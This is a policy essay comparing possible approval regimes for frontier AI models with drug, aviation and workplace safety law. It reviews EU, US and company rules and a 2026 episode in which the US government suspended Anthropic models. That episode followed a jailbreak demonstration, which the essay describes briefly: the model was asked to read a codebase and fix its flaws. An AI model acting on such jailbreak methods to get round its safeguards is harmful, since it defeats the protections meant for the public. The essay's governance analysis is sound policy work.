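The main proposals for AI approval differ on what the regulator should approve. *Safe before sale* bases its proposal on the FDA's treatment of the riskiest class of medical devices, and would require approval of the general-purpose model itself before release. The developer would have to satisfy the regulator that the model was safe, with the help of independent audits. Existing agencies would then approve particular uses according to their risk, so an approved model might still need separate permission for a use such as medical diagnosis.

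The AI Now Institute is more sceptical about judging the model itself. It thinks FDA-style review works best for a finished application, because a regulator can test whether the application does what its maker claims. For a general model, it may be impossible to identify every possible harm in advance. The institute suggests looking instead to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and asking at least for clear documentation of the model and its training data.

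Approving a model for specific uses gives the regulator something like a medicine's indication, and would be a real improvement for hospitals, banks and courts. It does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal will not apply for permission to use a model for fraud or a biological attack, and may be able to do either through a product approved for something harmless. A regulator concerned about catastrophe must therefore also make some decision about the model itself, even though the evidence for that decision will be weaker.

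A regulator could also approve a model only for certain users. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies. In medicine, the controlled access programme for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab has the same purpose. The developer has to know who its customers are and be able to cut them off, which it can do when the model runs on its servers but not once the weights are public.

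Staged release widens access as evidence accumulates, as drug trials do when they move from a few volunteers to large groups. Similarly, American chemicals law requires a company with permission for test marketing to stay within declared limits on the quantity and the number of people exposed. Small stages can reveal common faults while few people are affected. They are worse at revealing misuse, because the trusted customers who get a model first are the least likely to attack anyone with it. If the possible harm is a single irreversible disaster, it isn't safe to discover it at any stage.

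### Certification on the aircraft model

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft. To get permission to train, a developer would submit details of the model, a timetable and a forecast of how its abilities will develop, and the regulator would check the agreed safety and security measures. A "certification basis" would list the requirements for release. A model that met them all would get a "deployment card" with the conditions for legal use, along with instructions for keeping it safe after release.

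Separate requirements suit a model that could do harm in several unrelated ways. A developer would have to show both that the weights were secure and that the model would not help to make a weapon, and could not make up for failing one requirement by doing well on the other. But the requirements would not protect people from dangers missing from the list. Salvador counts writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments among the main difficulties, so aircraft certification does not solve the problem of how to measure those dangers.

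Salvador also supports the choice with aviation's safety record, noting that American commercial flights had caused only two deaths since 2010. That figure makes the certification system look more reliable than it was, because it leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing and certified the plane with dangerously flawed flight-control software. An AI regulator with few experts of its own might be tempted to rely on developers in the same way.

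Certification also differs from drug approval in that it does not require evidence of benefit. The FAA assesses whether an aircraft is safe, without considering whether the public needs another one. Salvador's scheme likewise requires a model to be safe enough for release, but does not require proof that it is useful. The regulator avoids having to measure benefits, but cannot weigh them against harms as medicines regulators do. It must therefore set an acceptable level of risk in some other way.

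### Making developers justify a system first

Like medicines law, these designs put the burden of proof on the developer, and this is probably the easiest feature to carry over. The developer knows the model best and stands to profit from it, so it makes sense for the developer to gather the evidence and to be refused if the evidence falls short.

The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale have extended this idea beyond frontier models. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they proposed that the law should presume high-risk AI models unlawful until developers show that the models are not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. They developed this into a case for licensing in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). Unlike a benefit-risk balance, their test would fail a system that discriminated unlawfully, however useful it was. It would also protect the people a system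 is used on, whom a test of customer satisfaction would ignore.

They concede that such a standard might look unworkable when so many firms already use AI, and suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies. That would also reduce the risk, acknowledged in *Safe before sale*, that compliance costs drive out small developers and leave the market to big ones.

A regulator that puts the burden of proof on developers also has to set a standard of proof. It would refuse every model if developers had to show that catastrophe was impossible, but accepting a few days of clean tests would mean approving models whose worst risks nobody had measured. Drug regulators settled on their standards over many decades, helped by advances in statistics and pharmacology.

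Carpenter and Ezell think that AI regulators could learn in a similar way, beginning with registration and incident reports. American drug law followed roughly this path. From 1906 the government could act against dangerous drugs on sale, but for decades it could not require approval for most of them. Carpenter and Ezell also see a drawback to waiting, because the worst AI disasters might be very hard to recover from. Congress strengthened drug law only after disasters, but a legislature that feared a much larger disaster from AI would have good reason to create the power to refuse a model even before the tests for models were as good as those for medicines.

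## Which AI rules and company policies already allow a model to be refused?

Neither the European Union nor the United States legally requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before it goes on the market. The European Commission can order a model off the market after its release, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two models offline. In most other cases the developer decides whether to withhold a model, under its own policy, which it can change.

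### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer doesn't need permission to release such a model, but must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

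Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The burden of proof falls on the regulator, roughly as it does for a medicine already on sale. Before the Commission can request extra safeguards, its own evaluation of the model must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. That standard is close to the "solid and convincing evidence" the European court required in the slimming-pill case. Article 93 doesn't set this condition for withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate, but a court would be unlikely to accept a weaker reason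 for the harsher measure. The AI Act has no equivalent of the stage before a medicine's first sale, when the regulator's position is strongest.

The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers safeguards that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The EMA similarly looks for workable conditions before it refuses a drug. Article 93 does not mention benefits. A developer could raise them indirectly, since EU law requires measures under that article to be proportionate, but it never has to prove that its model benefits anyone.

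### The Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments

Many leading developers show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter contains a step called systemic risk acceptance determination. The developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, usually by defining tiers of capability, and then compares each model with those tiers, leaving a margin for error. It may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them before continuing, and the measures listed include withholding, restricting or recalling the model.

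On paper, this is a firm duty to withhold a model, and it covers development and internal use as well as sale. Its weakness is that the developer sets the acceptable level of risk and then judges its own model against it, as if a drug company chose the pass mark for its own trial and then graded the results. The Commission's AI Office receives a report on each model and can take the matter further, but its approval isn't required.

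Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made an earlier version of this promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

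HSE also uses "intolerable" for its top region of risk. Under both its scheme and the Seoul commitments, a risk above the limit rules out the activity whatever its benefits. But HSE publishes numerical limits, while the Seoul signatories set their own and face no penalty for ignoring them.

Since August 2023, a company in China has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can therefore refuse a service before its release. They are mainly concerned with its output, including on politics, so the system is a poor guide to judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

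### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report on each new frontier model they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but no official approves the framework or the model.

The law does let California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to follow its own framework. So if a company has written that it will not release a model above a certain level of risk, the state can penalise it for releasing one. The company can avoid the penalty by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

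The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois law, SB 315, adds annual independent audits from 2028, but an auditor who finds that a developer has broken its own rules cannot delay a release. Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, calls them "transparency legislation" in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* and argues that transparency is no longer enough.

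### Washington from May to October 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. It withheld all models of that class from the public, partly because they were good at getting around cybersecurity defences, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Hassett's remark about proving models safe "just like an FDA drug" came on 6 May. Fortune (2026) reported that by then a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The government had no power to act on a bad result.

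The White House soon backed away from the comparison. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, quotes its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as saying the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". In late May the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on AI after inviting industry leaders to the signing, and President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

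The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the government no power to refuse a model. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The test does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

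On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public. Three days later, the US government ordered it by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers.

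The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said it had found only minor, already known weaknesses in the demonstration, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Testers inside and outside the government had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

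Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem. But the government did not publish its case, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was justified. A European authority that suspends a medicine must rely on one of the grounds in the directive. A British inspector can stop work immediately on a reasonable suspicion, much as the Commerce Department stopped Fable, but the employer can then take the evidence to a tribunal.

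Anthropic also objected to the standard the order seemed to apply. No developer can rule out every narrow jailbreak, so the company argued that treating one as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Medicines regulators face the same difficulty with side effects. They weigh benefits against harms and ask what a new drug adds to those already on sale. Anthropic made a similar comparison with existing products when it said its safeguards reduced Fable's risks to the level of models already in use, but there was no public test that required anyone to respond to this argument.

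The legal basis was also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to control chip sales to China, but never to cut off everyone who was not American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of its kind. A power over weapons of mass destruction was an awkward fit if the concern really was a method of finding software flaws.

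Just Security argued in a separate article on the June order that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit scheme without a basis in statute. That may be right, but a court can only stop a scheme that somebody challenges, and Anthropic complied the same day and negotiated.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported that OpenAI also said it did not want such government reviews to become the normal route to release.

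The Commerce Department dropped the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable was back online the next day, 19 days after the order. The Cato Institute noted that it returned with new safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models. The equivalent for a medicine would be suspending its authorisation and then restoring it with extra risk minimisation measures. Doctors can read the conditions on lecanemab, but nobody outside the talks knew what standard Fable had failed or later met.

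On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI". PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports his remark alongside the government's intervention against Anthropic a few weeks earlier. Five days after the interview, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release of GPT-5.6, after the company had waited 12 days for permission it did not officially need.

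The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step had created one. He argued that the government now decided what standard a model had to meet, who got it early and when the public could have it, and that a company that had watched what happened to Anthropic was unlikely to treat the next request as optional. Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice.

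*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), which appeared in the legal publication *Lawfare* in October, reports that four months after the order, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A drug company can look up the grounds on which the FDA must refuse its product, but an AI company may have to learn the grounds for refusing its model from a letter.

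Calling this arrangement "licensing" overstates how settled it is. It rests on two episodes, and in both the government backed down or consented within three weeks. But the episodes do show that an American government can keep a frontier model from the public, despite the disclaimers in its executive orders.

### What Anthropic has asked Congress for

Anthropic responded to the June directive by saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and outlines a process modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI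 research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only if the results showed unacceptable risks, and the law would need protections against political favouritism.

Because the scheme is limited to four dangers, a developer knows what it has to worry about, as with the closed lists in medicines law. Benefits do not count, so a model that failed on biological weapons could not make up for it by being useful to hospitals.

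In October, *Politico* published a much weaker bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. To block a model, the government would have to go to court and show an imminent catastrophic risk. If the evidence was insufficient, the model would stay on sale, whereas in drug approval the burden of proof is on the company and insufficient evidence means refusal.

Anthropic's bill also requires the danger to be "imminent". The emergency power in American drug law likewise depends on an "imminent hazard", but it lets the health secretary suspend a drug first and hold a hearing afterwards, while Anthropic's bill would make the government win its case first. The government would have to rely on tests that cannot yet be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A judge might accept that a model is dangerous and still not find that disaster is about to happen. The power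 would help against a model that someone was visibly using to prepare an attack, but it would be nearly useless for the ordinary decision about whether a new model is safe enough to release.

Amodei's November essay moves back towards stronger rules. Besides risk assessments and testing, he proposes evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to slow the frontier as a whole. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he adds that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect a developer from being sued. Europe's 1965 directive took the same position on liability for medicines. Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

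### What the companies' policies allow

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI would stop developing the model until it had specified them. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

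OpenAI's framework says the company may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A drug company cannot use a competitor's worse product as grounds for asking the FDA to lower its standard.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Nobody had shown that the model was that dangerous. OpenAI put on itself something like the burden of proof that a regulator puts on a drug maker, where an unanswered question is enough to hold back a medicine before its first sale.

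The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Before the company publicly releases a model that has reached one of these levels, staff must prepare a safety case and an internal governance body must find it adequate. For some capabilities, such as speeding up AI research, the company also wants a safety case before large-scale internal use.

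Both frameworks compare a model's risk with a threshold, not with its benefits. Unusually, Meta said in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 that it would also consider benefits. But it still committed to stop developing a model that reached the framework's highest risk level if it could not reduce the risk. A company that stands to earn billions from a release will consider the benefits whether or not its policy mentions them. Including them in the test might help if it forced the company to separate users' gains from its own.

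The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as taking back an earlier commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he complains that nothing in the new version would stop the company from releasing a finished model. Anthropic said it made the change because a developer that paused alone would leave the field to competitors that went ahead.

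Anthropic now publishes risk reports in place of the old commitment. The first report assesses the catastrophic risk the company's models pose in a few categories, given their capabilities and safeguards. Publishing a report has some value because it exposes the company's reasoning to criticism, but it cannot block a release.

Yet Anthropic has continued to withhold models. In August 2026 it reported that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, although its own staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a decision is about safety or business. European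 law reduces this problem for medicines by requiring companies to explain why they have withdrawn an application.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is withholding in the full sense, and it is separate from the six-week delay in training that he announced in the same essay. Anthropic loses some competitive ground by pausing, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei notes in the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces. But if Mowshowitz's reading of the policy still holds, no rule required Anthropic to pause or will prevent it from resuming whenever it chooses.

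The table compares the instruments.

| Instrument | Who decides | Who must prove what | Do benefits count? | Can the answer be no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission must justify the measure | Only through proportionality | Yes, after release |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer must find the risks acceptable by its own criteria | Not in the test | Yes |
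| Seoul commitments | The developer | The developer must keep risks below its own thresholds | No | Yes, but without a penalty for ignoring it |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer | The developer must disclose how it manages risk | No | Not from the state |
| US order of 2 June | The developer | Nobody | No | No |
| US export controls of 12 June | The Commerce Department | Unclear, because the reasons are secret | Unknown | Yes |
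| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court | The government must show imminent catastrophic risk | Not in the test | Yes |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | The company's own leaders or governance body | Staff must show that safeguards are adequate | Not in the test | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | The company | The company must publish its assessment | Left to the company | Only if it chooses |

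### For and against an "FDA for AI"

People were calling for prior review before Mythos. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment. In October 2026 Hinton, who helped to invent the technology, called for an approval system modelled on the FDA's. Amodei supports prior review even though his own products would have to pass it, but in the same June essay he worries that the FDA and EMA are too sceptical of new drugs and will delay the treatments that AI discovers.

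The public seems to support letting the government refuse a model. In a poll that Fortune (2026) reported in May, 87% of respondents wanted the government to have the power to block AI models that threaten national security. The question was easy to agree with because it left out delay, cost and who would decide.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, thinks the comparison with drugs is wrong. A drug is a physical substance that enters the body, whereas he regards a model as an information product, closer to software or publishing. Americans have long rejected official approval of books, and punish fraud or defamation after the event instead. The comparison with publishing is reasonable for a model that answers questions, but much less so for one that can break into a computer by itself. Punishment after the event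 also works badly when the harm could be very large and the culprit hard to find.

Castro also expects delay, noting that FAA safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. No AI developer could wait that long. The government's interventions in 2026 lasted 12 and 19 days, so delay on that scale is not inevitable, though a thorough review of a model would surely take longer than either. His argument about foreign competition is harder to answer. If developers abroad publish the weights of comparable models, an American refusal will burden American companies without keeping the capability from criminals. A refusal may still allow time to repair vulnerable software. Castro would rather see effort go into those repairs, and more money into CAISI's voluntary testing.

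Krishnan objected mainly to bureaucracy. He said that a central agency would force developers to bring in lawyers before every release, which would put "sand in the gears". But the informal system his colleagues had built required even more lawyers, because companies had to negotiate with officials about unpublished standards.

Castro warned in May that technical decisions become political once release depends on permission. The Fable episode gave the warning some support. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months and had designated it a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. Conner thought the action might have been legitimate, but that the secrecy made it impossible to know. He imagined a president giving one party's national committee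 early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's.

But this happened without a licensing law. A government that wants to punish a developer can use export controls, contracts or procurement rules, so political decisions are a danger even without an approval statute. A statute could reduce that danger by requiring published reasons and allowing an appeal. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

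The Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion, although it regards FDA-style approval as deeply flawed and expects any such agency to favour some companies and punish others. It judged the system of summer 2026 to be worse than formal licensing, because a company can at least see an established agency's reasons and contest them. Cato therefore asked Congress for a statute limited to significant risks, with clear criteria and constitutional checks on the regulator.

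## How would the two tests judge the same model?

The benefit-risk balance and the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) can give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model that could help someone carry out an enormous attack. If the developer releases it without safeguards, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 100,000 people, which is an average of 100 deaths a year. These figures are hypothetical, because current tests of AI models cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

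### Which safeguards the developer has to buy

The developer can choose from two safeguards. Safeguard A, perhaps filters combined with monitoring, would remove 90% of the risk for £50 million a year. Safeguard B, perhaps vetting every customer, would halve the remaining risk for £500 million a year. Each death averted counts as a benefit of £2 million, and a safeguard is grossly disproportionate if it costs more than 10 times its benefit. HSE has used figures close to both.

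A would prevent 90 deaths a year, a benefit of £180 million, so it is a bargain even in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. B would then prevent five of the ten remaining deaths, a benefit of £10 million, and would cost 50 times as much. ALARP therefore requires A but not B. (The order matters. Without A, B would prevent 50 deaths a year and cost only five times its benefit, so a developer that had overlooked A would have to buy B.)

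A factor of 10 may be too low for this model, since HSE's solicitor thought the judgement should reflect how many people could die at once. If the factor were 50, the developer would have to buy B as well.

The benefit-risk test is weaker here. Suppose the model is worth £5 billion a year to its users and, without any safeguard, causes an average of £200 million of harm a year. The benefits are then 25 times the harm, so a regulator who applied only this test would have no reason to insist on safeguard A. American drug law has much the same gap, because the FDA can impose its strictest safeguards only on a drug it could not otherwise approve.

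*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains that European law requires makers of medical devices to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio. In 2010 the Commission objected to an industry standard that treated this rule as equivalent to ALARP, and the revised standard left no room for economic considerations. On that reading the developer would have to buy B, at £100 million for each life saved, as long as B did not make the model less useful.

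The Commission's draft of the AI Act used the same phrase, "as far as possible", without mentioning the benefit-risk ratio. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable and argued for a standard of reasonableness instead. They noted that some consultants had simply told device makers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. That is a good argument for ALARP, under which the developer has to show the calculation to an inspector or a court. (The Act as adopted requires risk reduction as far as "technically feasible", but for a category of high-risk uses that is separate from its rules on frontier models.)

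So far, ALARP has worked best for narrow AI models. Di Francesco and colleagues tested an image model on 246 X-rays of welds, and it passed 2 of the 64 cracked ones as sound. They compared having a human inspect every weld, using the model alone, and having the inspector check only the welds that the model flagged as seriously damaged. If cracks were the only defect, the third method was best when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. They could work this out because they knew the right answer for every image and could put a price on an inspection, a repair and a failure. They also counted the model's benefits and the risk of existing practice, so their version of ALARP is already partly a benefit-risk test.

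### Withholding as a safeguard

With A in place, the developer could prevent the remaining ten expected deaths by not releasing the model. The courts have not settled whether ALARP can require an employer to give up an activity, but a developer with other models to sell could withhold this one and stay in business. This example therefore assumes that withholding counts as a precaution, and that its cost is the benefit people would have had from the model, minus the cost of A.

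Preventing ten deaths a year is worth £20 million. If the model's benefit is £100 million a year, withholding it costs five times what it achieves. That is not grossly disproportionate, so ALARP requires the developer to withhold the model. A regulator using a plain benefit-risk test would approve the model, because £100 million is more than £20 million. If the benefit is £5 billion a year, withholding the model costs 250 times what it achieves, and the developer can release it under either test.

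The regulator would refuse the model only if its benefit was below £20 million a year, whereas ALARP would keep it unreleased if the benefit was anything up to £200 million a year. ALARP is therefore the stricter test here, although medicines law is usually seen as the stricter system. The difference comes entirely from the factor of 10. No law fixes the weights in a benefit-risk balance, so a medicines regulator who valued avoiding a death from the model at £20 million instead of £2 million would reach the same answer as ALARP.

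The tests also differ over whose losses count. UKOPA's slides on HSE's guidance count the employer's business losses from a shutdown, but not its customers' losses. If the developer kept £150 million of the £5 billion as profit, withholding would cost 7.5 times its benefit by this measure, and the developer would have to withhold the model even though its users would lose £4.85 billion a year. A medicines regulator counts what patients gain and ignores the company's profit, which makes much more sense for a decision about the public.

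Rivals weaken the case for withholding a model only if they would replace more of its danger than of its benefit. A developer may object that criminals could get the same help from a rival's model, but honest users could switch too. Suppose the model is worth £100 million a year and nine tenths of both its danger and its benefit would move to rivals. Withholding it would then prevent one death a year, worth £2 million, and cost £10 million, so the ratio would still be 5. One company framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Ziosi and colleagues also warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each new model adds little to the existing risk while the total keeps growing.

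In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, a standard risk assessment would appear to make the severity infinite. They think ALARP eases the problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk can decide that reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate and deploy the system anyway.

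ALARP helps in this way only if withholding the model does not count as a precaution. If it does count, and the harm is treated as infinite, the harm outweighs any benefit and the developer can release nothing. Putting a finite value on the harm still gives a very strict rule. There are about eight billion people, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing them all is an average of 8,000 deaths a year, or £16 billion at £2 million a death. Under either test, a model worth £5 billion a year would stay unreleased. If withholding does not count, the developer can release the model once it has bought every proportionate safeguard, whatever the remaining risk, which may be tolerable for a chemical plant but not for a model that could kill everyone.

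### Adding a limit for large accidents

HSE's limit for large accidents is a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of killing 50 or more people. Read literally, this would allow the invented model, because safeguard A reduces the yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people to 1 in 10,000.

That reading treats 50 deaths and 100,000 deaths as equally bad, so we have to assume how the limit should tighten as the number of deaths grows. The simplest assumption is that an accident that would kill twice as many people must be half as likely. For *N* deaths, the limit is then 1/5,000 × 50/*N*, which is 1 in 10 million a year for 100,000 deaths. With A, the model's risk is 1,000 times this limit, and with both safeguards it is 500 times the limit.

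Some regulators tighten their limits faster than this. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear rule, under which the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| How the limit changes with the number of deaths | Yearly limit for 100,000 deaths | The model with safeguard A |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit, unchanged above 50 deaths | 1 in 5,000 | Within the limit |
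| HSE's limit, falling in proportion to deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times over |
| HSE's limit, falling with the square of deaths | 1 in 20 billion | 2 million times over |
| The Dutch nuclear rule | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 billion times over |

None of these rows is official guidance on AI. But the model fails by a wide margin unless the limit stays at the level set for 50 deaths, no matter how many people could die.

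For a frontier model, a limit on societal risk matters far more than a limit on the risk to each person, which would not rule out this model. If all the deaths were in Britain, which has about 70 million people, ten expected deaths a year would give each person a 1 in 7 million annual risk of death from the model. HSE regards a risk that small as broadly acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between individual and societal risk to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop probabilistic risk analysis.

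A risk above the limit is intolerable, and HSE's guidance for major hazard sites says that an operator with such a risk cannot show that it is ALARP and must reduce it "almost irrespective of cost". The developer would therefore have to buy B and, since B would not reduce the risk nearly enough, withhold the model, whether it was worth £100 million or £5 billion a year.

Koessler and colleagues describe this combination, an absolute limit with ALARP below it, as common in dangerous industries. They add that regulators should consider benefits when setting such a limit, even though they ignore benefits when applying it. A government that expected large benefits from AI could therefore choose a looser limit than HSE's. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one death, and measured that benefit by airlines' revenue. The same method would undervalue AI,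 because much of the value of a scientific discovery goes to people outside the company that made it.

Nobody has yet set a usable limit of this kind for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that existing thresholds mostly use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", without the numbers a regulator would need to enforce them consistently. In aviation, the FAA sets the limit, not the manufacturer. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may occur no more than once in 114,155 years of continuous flight. With safeguard A, the invented model would kill 100,000 people about 11 times as often as that limit allows. The aviation limit applies to each of the world's thousands of aircraft, but a crash kills a few hundred people at most.

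### When nobody can bound the probability

So far the risk has been treated as known, but nobody knows it. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any yearly probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, even with A in place. The table shows the probability above which the model would stay unreleased under each test.

| Test | Benefit of £100 million a year | Benefit of £5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
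| Plain benefit-risk balance | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40 |
| ALARP, counting withholding | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400 |
| HSE's limit, falling in proportion to deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

The first four of these probabilities fall well inside the range the evidence allows, so neither calculation can settle the matter. The limit comes closer to settling it, because the model would meet the limit only if the most optimistic estimate were true. Experience would not narrow the range in time, since it would take about 30,000 years without the event occurring to show with 95% confidence that its yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000.

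The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. Under medicines law, a lack of information is itself a reason to refuse, so both the developer and the people who would have used the model lose out. If the true risk were 1 in 10 million, those people would give up as much as £5 billion a year to prevent an average of one death a century.

Under ordinary workplace law, the developer could release the model without showing its calculation to anyone, and might not have to defend that calculation until after the disaster. If the true risk was 1 in 10, an average of 10,000 members of the public would die each year until an inspector or a court stepped in.

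Some of these losses are easier to reverse than others. If the developer spends six months gathering better evidence, the delay costs £50 million at the lower benefit and £2.5 billion at the higher one, but the developer can still release the model afterwards.

A government could combine ALARP, the test used in factories, with the burden of proof that drug companies bear. Offshore operators have to satisfy the regulator before they start, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would likewise require developers to show that their models stay within set limits.

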